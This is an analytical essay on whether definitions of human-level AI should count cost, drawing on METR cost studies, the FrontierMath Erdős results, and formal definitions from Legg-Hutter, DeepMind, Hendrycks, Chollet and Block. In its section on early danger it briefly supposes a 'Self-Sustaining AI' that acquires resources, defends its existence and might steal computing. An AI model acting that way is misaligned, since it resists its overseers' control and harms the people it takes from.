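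Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful AI runs on METR's software and research tasks, some of which take people hours, cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would. They took this as a sign that developers could spend much more on computation and still compete with people on cost.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) asks whether AI's cost advantage over human workers is shrinking. METR mainly measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The horizon has grown exponentially, but the spending needed to reach it may have too. Ord took a METR chart of time horizon against spending per task and divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost. At their most economical, models cost between 40 cents and $40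 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits, they cost much more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would mean practical uses of AI fall further and further behind the METR trend. Ord also warned that the chart's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and might be several times too high.

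The LessWrong post used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated that successful runs on tasks near each model's time horizon cost roughly 3% as much as human work for current frontier models, with no upward trend in that share. Even when the post counted only successes that cost less than one thirty-second of the human price, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

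The two analyses differ mainly because the spending in Ord's chart is the maximum allowed for any one task. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so the maximum must be enough to pay for those. Ord then divided this maximum by the shorter horizon. For GPT-5, this is like dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. According to the post, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas reaching a horizon of that length under Ord's method takes a budget of more than $10.

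The post has the better method for estimating what a typical success costs. But its figure of 3% of the human cost doesn't include failures or checking, and most of METR's tasks are scored automatically. A two-hour task costs $240 at Ord's rate of $120 an hour, and 3% of that is $7.20. If half the attempts fail and each failure costs as much as a success, the cost per success is $14.40, or 6% of the human cost. If each attempt also needs a $30 check, the cost per success rises to $74.40, or 31%. The machine is still much cheaper than the person, but checking now makes up four-fifths of its cost.

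The comparison could change for much longer tasks. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) models an agent whose chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. The human cost grows in proportion to the task's length, but the agent's cost per success grows exponentially because it fails more often. Suppose each attempt costs 3% of the human price and the half-life is two hours. For a task of *t* hours, the agent's cost per success is then 0.03 × 2^(*t*/2) times the human cost, and the two are equal at about ten hours. Halving the price of an attempt moves that point only to about twelve hours, while doubling the half-life moves it to about twenty. If this model is right, reliability matters far more than price for long jobs.

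Stakenborg's model is least convincing where someone can catch mistakes along the way, because then the agent doesn't have to start over. There is also an objection to measuring human work in hours. A commenter in *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord* argues that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much, in which case a buyer might accept a rising hourly cost. There is little data to settle the matter, since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

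### Work that no person has done at any wage

In 2026, AI began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics, which have no human price to compare with. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized and that were still unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, and gets one attempt with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours.

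GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours of working time and proved another for $247 in 16 hours.

Those two prices leave out the 66 attempts that failed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, the $300 budget divided by the 3% success rate. Their further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, brought the number of solved conjectures to five. All their attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved, although the most expensive successful attempt cost only $1,384. Part of the total went on solving the same conjectures again, so $44,000 is not a clean estimate of what a new solution costs.

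The score depended on the token price. OpenAI hadn't published prices for Astra at the time of the run, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs at the rates of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and lowered the score from three solutions to two, because the third was within the budget at Sol's prices but had cost $405 at Astra's.

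AI companies rarely publish figures like these for their own results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success but did not say how many or at what cost. In October 2026, OpenAI released over 700 proofs. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by the end of that month, many of them in OpenAI's release.

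Even complete figures for the machine can't be compared with a human cost if no human has solved the problem. One of the conjectures that Astra disproved had been open since 1931. If the human success rate is zero, the human cost is infinite and the cost ratio is zero, so the machine passes whether it spends $405 or $405 million. Alternatively, the problem may fall outside the definition because human workers don't do it. In either case, the cost clause doesn't limit what the machine can spend.

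Estimating a human price doesn't work well either. Erdős offered cash prizes for some of his problems, based on how hard or important he thought they were. Unlike a wage, though, a prize pays nothing for failed attempts, and mathematicians mostly had other reasons to try. A human price could also appear later, if a mathematician solved the problem. If one had settled the 1931 conjecture after three years' work at $100,000 a year, the price would have been $300,000, or far more if it included the work of everyone who had tried and failed before.

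By any of these standards, $10,000 is probably cheap for such a result, and Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that it may be considered modest. But the proofs are evidence about capability, and they matter most to definitions that ignore cost. They don't show that AI can do an accountant's work for less than an accountant. Testing a cost clause requires looking at work that people already do for pay.

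### Plotting capability against cost

Researchers can plot how much machines and people each achieve at different levels of spending, instead of choosing one price limit. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) does this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

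For the human curve, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each improvement. METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. For the machine curves, it gave six AI agents the contest's code from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments over five days. It then retested their solutions to remove gains that were only noise.

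The agents' progress rose with spending at first and then flattened, while METR drew human progress as a straight line. The "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which the two lines cross. Agents achieve more than people for the same money only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The two oldest models made no real progress. Opus 4.8 finished with a gain of about 1.5%, and METR estimates that $10,000 of human labor would have produced a 4% gain.

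A single cost ratio would hide this pattern, because the same agent is cheaper than people for a small improvement and more expensive for a large one. With the curves, readers can compare the two at whatever budget matters to them. A company with $1,000 to spend can look at the low-budget end of the chart, and a government worried about what a rich lab could do can look at the high-budget end. The curves also show whether more money would help. If an agent's curve has gone flat well below the human level, the agent lacks the ability, but if the curve is still rising, a larger budget may be all it needs.

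The method also works without a human curve. For example, researchers could plot how many Erdős conjectures a model solves against the budget for each attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom hope that someone will do this systematically.

But the curves still require the same choices as a cost ratio. METR's results depend heavily on its estimate of the human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1% gain, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The agent and human costs also cover different things. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 powerful chips. The human figure covers only labor, although the two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR thinks a more economical setup would lower the agents' costs without dramatically changing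 their horizons.

Quality is also hard to show on the chart. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and rejected the rest largely because it relied on brittle tricks. The comparison also leaves out people who work with AI, who might do better than people or AI alone. The results are already old. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become ...* points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which all came out before the article.

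An expenditure horizon exists only if people overtake the machine at some budget. METR expects that agents will eventually stay ahead at every budget, so the curves will no longer cross. On that task, the machine would then meet a human-cost definition for both small and large jobs. METR writes that if the same were true across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

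## Definitions that count capability at any cost

Any-cost definitions depend only on how well a machine performs, so they don't require the numbers in a cost ratio. The main ones are a mathematical formula from 2007, a set of levels from Google DeepMind, and a score out of 100% adapted from human intelligence tests. They differ in how they treat speed.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any system, from a fly to a learning program. Informally, they mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them with an observation and a reward. The two take turns. The formula is:

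Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a 20-bit description therefore counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description.

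IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complicated environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude program that records which actions earned rewards scores higher, because it can learn something in almost any environment.

AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. On each turn, it considers every environment that fits its experience, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Even if one could, the calculation over possible futures would be far too large to carry out.

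The formula has no term for the amount of computation the agent uses, its price or its speed. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a century over every move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second each. Legg and Hutter left resources out deliberately, calling limits on them in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that the limits are superfluous if every real machine faces them anyway, and wrong if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human, which nobody would call more intelligent than the human just for having a smaller brain. Likewise, they held that inefficiency doesn't matter in a machine that looks up its replies in a gigantic table,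 as long as it performs well.

Legg and Hutter describe getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation as a key goal of AI research, but they treat this efficiency as a separate quantity from intelligence.

Universal intelligence is a scale that doesn't specify where human level falls. Legg and Hutter didn't know how high a person would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with people, whose brains are specialized for human senses. Nobody can compute an exact score for a machine either, though Legg and Veness worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The scale's weights rest on Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are preferable, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this basis for the definition. Different weights could change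 which of two agents scores higher, but they wouldn't make the score depend on cost.

### DeepMind's levels of AGI

Legg also co-wrote Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), which proposes a common scale for comparing machines with people. An AI is "Competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. "Expert" AI reaches the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" AI reaches the 99th, and "Superhuman" AI beats everyone. To count as Competent AGI, a system has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think this level best matches most earlier definitions of AGI. They placed the leading chatbots of September 2023 one level below it, at "Emerging".

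"Levels of AGI" sets out six principles for defining AGI, two of which are relevant to cost. "Capabilities, not processes" means that a system is judged by what it can accomplish, so it doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious. "Potential, not deployment" means that demonstrating a capability is enough. If the definition required real-world use, legal, social and ethical obstacles could keep a system from counting as AGI even after the technology worked.

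The levels have no limit on price or speed. But the second principle doesn't fully settle whether cost matters, because Morris and colleagues exclude only non-technical obstacles, and price is partly technical. They distinguish actual labor substitution from being "capable of substituting for labor". It is debatable whether a machine that can do a worker's job, but costs a thousand times the worker's wage, is capable of substituting for that worker.

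Another principle is that tests should resemble tasks people value in real life, which makes the price harder to ignore. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but possibly only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures. A language model has a similar gap if it gets its best score at a setting that few customers can afford.

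DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), deals with speed more directly. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI on each one with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. It doesn't include price, and it would measure response speed separately, because speed depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. A system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, but both could have the same ten scores.

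### Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that thinks at least as broadly and skilfully as a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results.

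| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

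These scores are well out of date, but the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no others in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4, an early 2026 model, to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

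Speed consists of ten tests worth 1% each, such as reading, simple arithmetic, reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. A system earns each point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, including any time it spends "thinking". GPT-5 earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic.

The speed tests discourage a system from reasoning at length about simple questions, but they don't limit spending. A developer can buy faster chips, or run a thousand attempts at once, which takes about as long as one attempt but costs a thousand times as much. And because the tests cover only simple tasks, they don't limit how long a system can take on a hard problem.

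Hendrycks and colleagues put affordability into a separate concept, "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks "more effectively and affordably" and so makes human labor obsolete. Replacement AI is close to HLMI and includes physical work, which their AGI definition leaves out. They also reject profit as a sign of AGI, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions.

Hendrycks and colleagues do mention cost when they discuss memory. Current models can't store new long-term memories, so users make up for this by feeding the whole record of a job back to the model each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that is inefficient and computationally expensive, and that fails on tasks with weeks of accumulated context. A strict any-cost definition would accept the workaround if enough money could make it succeed. They test for the underlying ability instead,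 which is closer to a requirement about how the system works.

Their definition also leaves open how much human help the AI may have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performance in response to prompts is enough. If a person has to write the prompts, that person's wages are part of the work's cost.

### Two hard cases

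Suppose an AI can do any office job as well as a typical worker, but needs a whole data center to do the work of one clerk. If the data center draws 100 megawatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone costs about $70 million a year, or about 1,400 times the pay of a clerk who earns $50,000.

Suppose a different AI is cheap to run and answers every question at least as well as a skilled person, but takes a century for each answer.

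| Definition | Data center per clerk | Century per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No penalty | No penalty |
| Levels of AGI | Passes | Passes on paper, but nobody could finish the tests |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Passes | Same on paper, with a very low separate score for speed |
| Ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | Passes if it is quick enough | Fails |

Under the Hendrycks definition, the slow AI loses the whole 10% for speed and some of the points for conversation and for recalling ideas quickly. It could still score over 80%, which sounds close to human. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against simple averaging on the grounds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would make the total zero if the score for speed were zero. Some older definitions would also exclude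 the slow AI. *AI Evaluation* (2014) quotes one that describes general intelligence as "quickness and quality of response" on all cognitive tasks.

### The argument that price depends on the market

One reason to leave cost out of the definition is that an AI could otherwise become human-level just because wages rose. Changes in chip and energy prices could also make a program gain or lose the status without any change to its code, whereas a person doesn't become less intelligent when food prices rise.

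This argument is strongest for machines that cost about as much as a worker. It is weak in the clerk example, because no ordinary change in wages or electricity prices would close a 1,400-fold cost gap. That gap comes mostly from the program and the hardware it needs.

The argument also applies to speed. A computer 876,000 times as fast could run the same program and cut the time per answer from a century to an hour. Anyone who leaves out price because it depends on the hardware should also leave out speed, or explain why speed is different. Burnell and colleagues are more consistent here than Hendrycks and colleagues, under whose definition the same program would score lower on slower chips.

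If machines are rated against people, their ratings can also change when people do. A program at the 50th percentile of skilled adults would drop below it if schools improved. Legg and Hutter raised this problem with IQ, which ranks a person against a group, and wanted an absolute measure for machines. Their formula avoids the problem, but it doesn't define a human level.

A definition could also limit computation or energy instead of money. If it required an AI to use no more power than a human brain, changes in wages and chip prices wouldn't affect whether the AI qualified. So the argument counts against using price, but it doesn't show that resources are irrelevant. To show that, defenders of any-cost definitions need something like the example of the rat.

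### The argument from possibility

A costly first demonstration also shows that the capability is possible. If a data center can do everything a clerk does, then no part of the job is beyond computers, and engineers have a working method that they can try to make cheaper. A definition with a cost clause would not count this demonstration, although it might be the most important step in the technology's development.

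The human brain already shows that a physical system can do a clerk's job. The demonstration also shows that a known method can do it on hardware people know how to build. How soon an affordable version follows depends on where the cost comes from. If the hardware is slow or the code is wasteful, the cost may fall quickly, and a tenfold drop every year would close a 1,400-fold gap in a little over three years. But if the method searches through possible plans, and each extra step in a plan doubles the work, then making computing a thousand times cheaper adds only about ten steps. In that case, success on short plans would be little evidence that the method could handle long ones affordably.

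The argument fails for the slow AI, because its first answer would arrive in a hundred years. Even then, one answer couldn't show that the system was general.

### The argument from early danger

As AI Impacts noted, some dangers and political reactions begin when AI becomes capable of something, even if it is not yet affordable. Hendrycks and colleagues define several dangerous kinds of AI without mentioning price. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. An attacker might need to succeed only once, so a state might accept a cost that would ruin a business.

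But these systems can arrive before or after AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues also say, because they need only particular abilities, not the full human range. A milestone for human-level AI could therefore come too late to serve as a warning of them, whether or not its definition requires cost-efficiency.

Another limit is that the data center replacing one clerk gives its owner very little new power, because anyone who can afford to run it could hire 1,400 clerks instead. An expensive AI is dangerous mainly if it can do things people can't, does things people would refuse to do, or pursues aims of its own. It probably could do some things people can't, because machine skills develop unevenly. A government might also react to the data center because it expects the price to fall.

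Cost still affects some dangers directly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "Self-Sustaining AI" that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. To do this, it has to earn or steal at least as much as it uses. That would be much harder for an AI that needs a data center than for one that runs on a few chips, and the theft would be harder to hide. The AI that takes a century per answer is hardly a threat, because people would have decades to respond to each move.

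### Why "at any cost" needs some limit

A definition that sets no limit on cost includes systems that nobody could ever run. AIXI is the extreme case, since no computer could run it even with unlimited money. Some ordinary programs could never finish in practice either. For example, a short program could try every possible sequence of 300 yes-or-no choices and keep the best, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ such sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a program counts as human-level because it *would* succeed with enough computing, then human-level AI may have existed on paper for decades, and its arrival is no longer something anyone can forecast.

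Legg and Hutter defend their formula by distinguishing a definition from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. This defense works for a scale, which can have a maximum that no machine reaches, but it helps less with a milestone, because people use milestones to say that something has happened.

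A weaker version of the any-cost definition requires that someone has run the system and that it did the work. AI Impacts raised the question of whether a human-level AI has to have been built. Morris and colleagues ask for a demonstration, which suggests that it does. Todd applies the same requirement to the claim that current models only need better software around them to become AGI, arguing that AGI isn't here yet if nobody has built that software. The requirement excludes AIXI, the 300-choice search and, for the next century, the slow AI, but it still allows the data center that replaces one clerk.

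It also limits cost indirectly, because somebody has to pay for the demonstration. Testing the clerk machine on a thousand tasks that take a day each would take nearly three years and about $190 million of electricity. A smaller sample would cost less but give weaker evidence that the system can do most cognitive work. Morris and colleagues expect an AGI would have to pass a very high share of a broad set of tests, though they hesitate to name a number.

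The date of the milestone then depends partly on who is willing to pay for a demonstration. Two labs could have the same program, and only the richer one could show that it works. This brings back some of the dependence on money that any-cost definitions were meant to avoid. The dependence is milder, though, because later price changes can't undo a demonstration that a program has already passed.

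## Definitions that make efficiency part of intelligence

Legg and Hutter would call a machine intelligent even if it looked up every reply in a gigantic table. Other researchers hold that a wasteful system is less intelligent than a person who gets the same results, not just more expensive. Suppose two students get the same exam mark, but one took a week of lessons and the other memorized the answers to ten thousand old questions. Most teachers would expect the first student to do better on a new kind of question. Definitions in this group count the resources a system used as well as what it achieved, though they differ in which resource they count.

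### Chollet's formula

The most detailed definition of this kind is in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that developers can buy skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in the knowledge or by training on unlimited data. Such skill is poor evidence of how the system would handle a task that nobody prepared it for. Chollet therefore treats skill as a product of intelligence, and defines intelligence itself as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

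I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value of solving it. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback that the system learns from, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to θ, so a system that learns a task half the time gets half the credit of one that always learns it.

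The other three terms are each an amount of information divided by the length in bits of the shortest program that solves the task. For priors, P, the amount is the part of that program that the system contains before training. For experience, E, it is the relevant information that training offers and the system doesn't yet have, added up over every step. Information that the system fails to learn counts again the next time it is offered. For generalization difficulty, GD, it is the part of the solution that is still missing given only the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

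Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In training, a system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the shortest rule from training also works in the test, the generalization difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's score.

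Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain new game well is 1,000 bits long, and three systems learn to play it equally well. Two of them start with 100 of those bits, and for them the game has a generalization difficulty of 0.6. One of these two learns the other 900 bits the first time it encounters them, while the other needs to encounter everything twice. The developers of the third system built in 900 of the bits, so at most 100 are missing and the game's generalization difficulty for that system can't be above 0.1.

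| System | P | E | GD | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns at the first showing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Needs everything twice | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Mostly built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The three play equally well, so they would score the same under a definition that ignores cost. Under Chollet's formula, the quick learner scores about twice as high as the slow one and six times as high as the system with the built-in knowledge.

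The formula counts relevant information rather than the number of examples, so it penalizes a model trained on most of the internet only for the text relevant to the task.

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's is impossible to calculate exactly and has no built-in human level. To compare a machine with people, Chollet would choose tasks that both can learn, fix one level of skill, and measure how much information each needs to reach it. Both should also start with similar knowledge, such as the innate human sense that objects persist when out of sight. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, turns this comparison into a milestone by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

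*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. That doubt seems reasonable. A doctor who needed twice as much training as a colleague, but now makes better diagnoses, would score lower on the part of Chollet's formula that measures efficiency, yet patients would still prefer the better diagnosis. Chollet, however, intends the formula to steer research toward systems that can adapt, not to serve as the one true definition or a basis for broad consensus.

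### Computation, time and energy

Chollet's formula has no term for computation. If two systems learn the same game from the same five examples, one in a second on a laptop and the other in a month in a data center, they get the same score. Chollet left computation out deliberately because he judged that efficiency with information was the most useful kind for advancing research at the time. He listed other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add to the formula, covering the computation needed to learn a skill and to use it, time, energy and risk. He expected these to matter in specialized applications.

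Chollet also noted that using information efficiently often saves energy and reduces risk. An animal that learns to avoid a predator after one encounter uses less energy and faces less danger than one that needs ten. Software can be an exception, because a program can make up for a shortage of examples by computing for longer on each one.

Ben Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) does include computation in a definition of intelligence. Goertzel built on Legg and Hutter's formula to define "pragmatic general intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals, giving more weight to likelier goals and environments. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" is that ability relative to the computational resources the system uses. If a data center and a laptop achieve the same goals, but the data center uses a million times as much computation, its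 score is a millionth of the laptop's.

Goertzel writes in *Intelligence, Mind* that one reason to care about efficiency is that designing AI becomes "remarkably easy" without it. AIXI, for example, fits in a few lines of mathematics. He adds that researchers disagree about whether such designs are useful. Some would start with a simple method that assumes nearly unlimited computing power and gradually make it more efficient, while others consider that assumption a fantasy.

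Dividing achievement by resources can rate a very simple system as more intelligent than a person. Suppose a person achieves goals worth 100 points with 1,000 units of computation, and a thermostat achieves goals worth one point with a thousandth of a unit. The person gets 0.1 points per unit and the thermostat gets 1,000, so by this measure the thermostat is ten thousand times as intelligent. Chollet's approach avoids this by comparing efficiency only between systems that reach the same level of skill. Human-cost definitions do something similar when they require the machine's work to be at least as good as a worker's.

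Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has to learn and act with too little knowledge and computing power to work out the best answer. This definition makes scarcity a condition of intelligence, instead of dividing performance by the resources used.

Wang argues that a good definition should stay close to how people use the word. People don't usually call a method intelligent if it solves a problem by checking every possibility, even when it works perfectly. If every program that solves a problem counts as intelligent, AI is just another name for automation. Wang also quotes a 1976 definition by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, who required a system to behave appropriately "within some limits of speed and complexity".

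AIXI isn't intelligent under Wang's definition because it depends on unlimited computation. But an AI that needs a data center to replace one clerk could still qualify. Even a data center can't consider every possible way of handling a difficult case, so the AI may have to adapt and take shortcuts as people do. Wang's definition doesn't specify how much computing is too much, or compare its cost with a clerk's wage.

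### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes a test, an hour of typed conversation with a judge, without any thought of its own. Before the test, a large team of programmers writes down every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might base them on what a particular person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha, would say.

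When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of the replies, including any clever puns.

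The table would have to be enormous. Block used an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences. With 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The number of conversations grows exponentially because each extra sentence multiplies it by 10¹⁵. The programmers could save space by storing a single good reply to each remark, so that only the judge's sentences, fifty an hour, create new branches. That still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches for one hour and 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for two.

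A limit on computing time wouldn't necessarily exclude Block's machine. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a lookup table uses memory to save computation, as people do when they know the answer to a calculation by heart. With a good index, the machine could find each reply in a few steps, so a rule that excludes it has to limit its size.

Block didn't think the machine's size mattered. He was attacking the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to converse sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a concept means. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior, and that the machine's processing is too elementary to count as intelligent.

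Block's argument doesn't depend on the machine being wasteful. He also imagined a universe in which matter is infinitely divisible, so that the whole table fits inside something the size of a human head. The machine would then be compact and perhaps cheap, but Block would still call it unintelligent. The machine's price plays no role in his view or in Legg and Hutter's.

### Adding a limit on size

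The computer scientist Stuart Shieber agreed that Block is right in principle, but argued that a conversation test can still rule out such a machine in practice. Under the "compact conception" in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

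A judge can't see how much storage the machine has, so Shieber's argument infers it from the conversations:

1. The judge chooses many conversations at random. If the machine handles at least three-quarters of them, it can very probably handle more than half of all possible conversations. The chance of being wrong is about 1 in 500 after 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ after 1,000.
2. A machine that relies on memorized replies needs a table covering that share of all possible conversations, and the table grows exponentially with their length.
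3. By a generous estimate, the universe can store no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of that size covers conversations containing about 670 bits of information, because 2⁶⁷⁰ is roughly 10²⁰⁰.
4. English carries about one bit of information per letter, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

Any machine that keeps passing tests longer than a minute must therefore be doing something other than looking up complete replies. The time limit hardly depends on the estimate of storage. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be under five minutes.

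In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) refined the calculation. A table as large as the universe could last 36.6 seconds in a Turing test. That limit falls to 26.9 seconds because the machine has to fetch its replies in time and signals can't travel faster than light. A machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimeter would last 5.6 seconds.

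Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, used the table for a different purpose in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), to show that some finite program could pass any conversation test of limited length. Because such a program exists in principle, anyone who claims that computers can never pass has to argue that passing would take too much time, memory or code.

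Aaronson also describes a stronger argument that others have made. A compact program can't store every reply, so explaining how it converses requires supposing that it represents ideas, learns and reasons. Its small size is then evidence of something like a mind. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position, since it implies that two systems that behave identically could differ in whether they are conscious because one is exponentially larger.

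Block had already considered a limit on exponential growth, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed, and gave three replies. One is that adopting the limit concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine. Another is that the limit is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to pass the test, a cleverly compressed version of Block's machine might qualify. If it has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also rely on methods that become unworkable on longer problems.

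Shieber's calculations resolve the worry about postponement for a machine that memorizes complete conversations, but not for a hybrid that combines a smaller table with other tricks. People might still fail a strict limit. AI agents might too, even though they are nothing like lookup tables, because their cost per success grows exponentially in Stakenborg's model.

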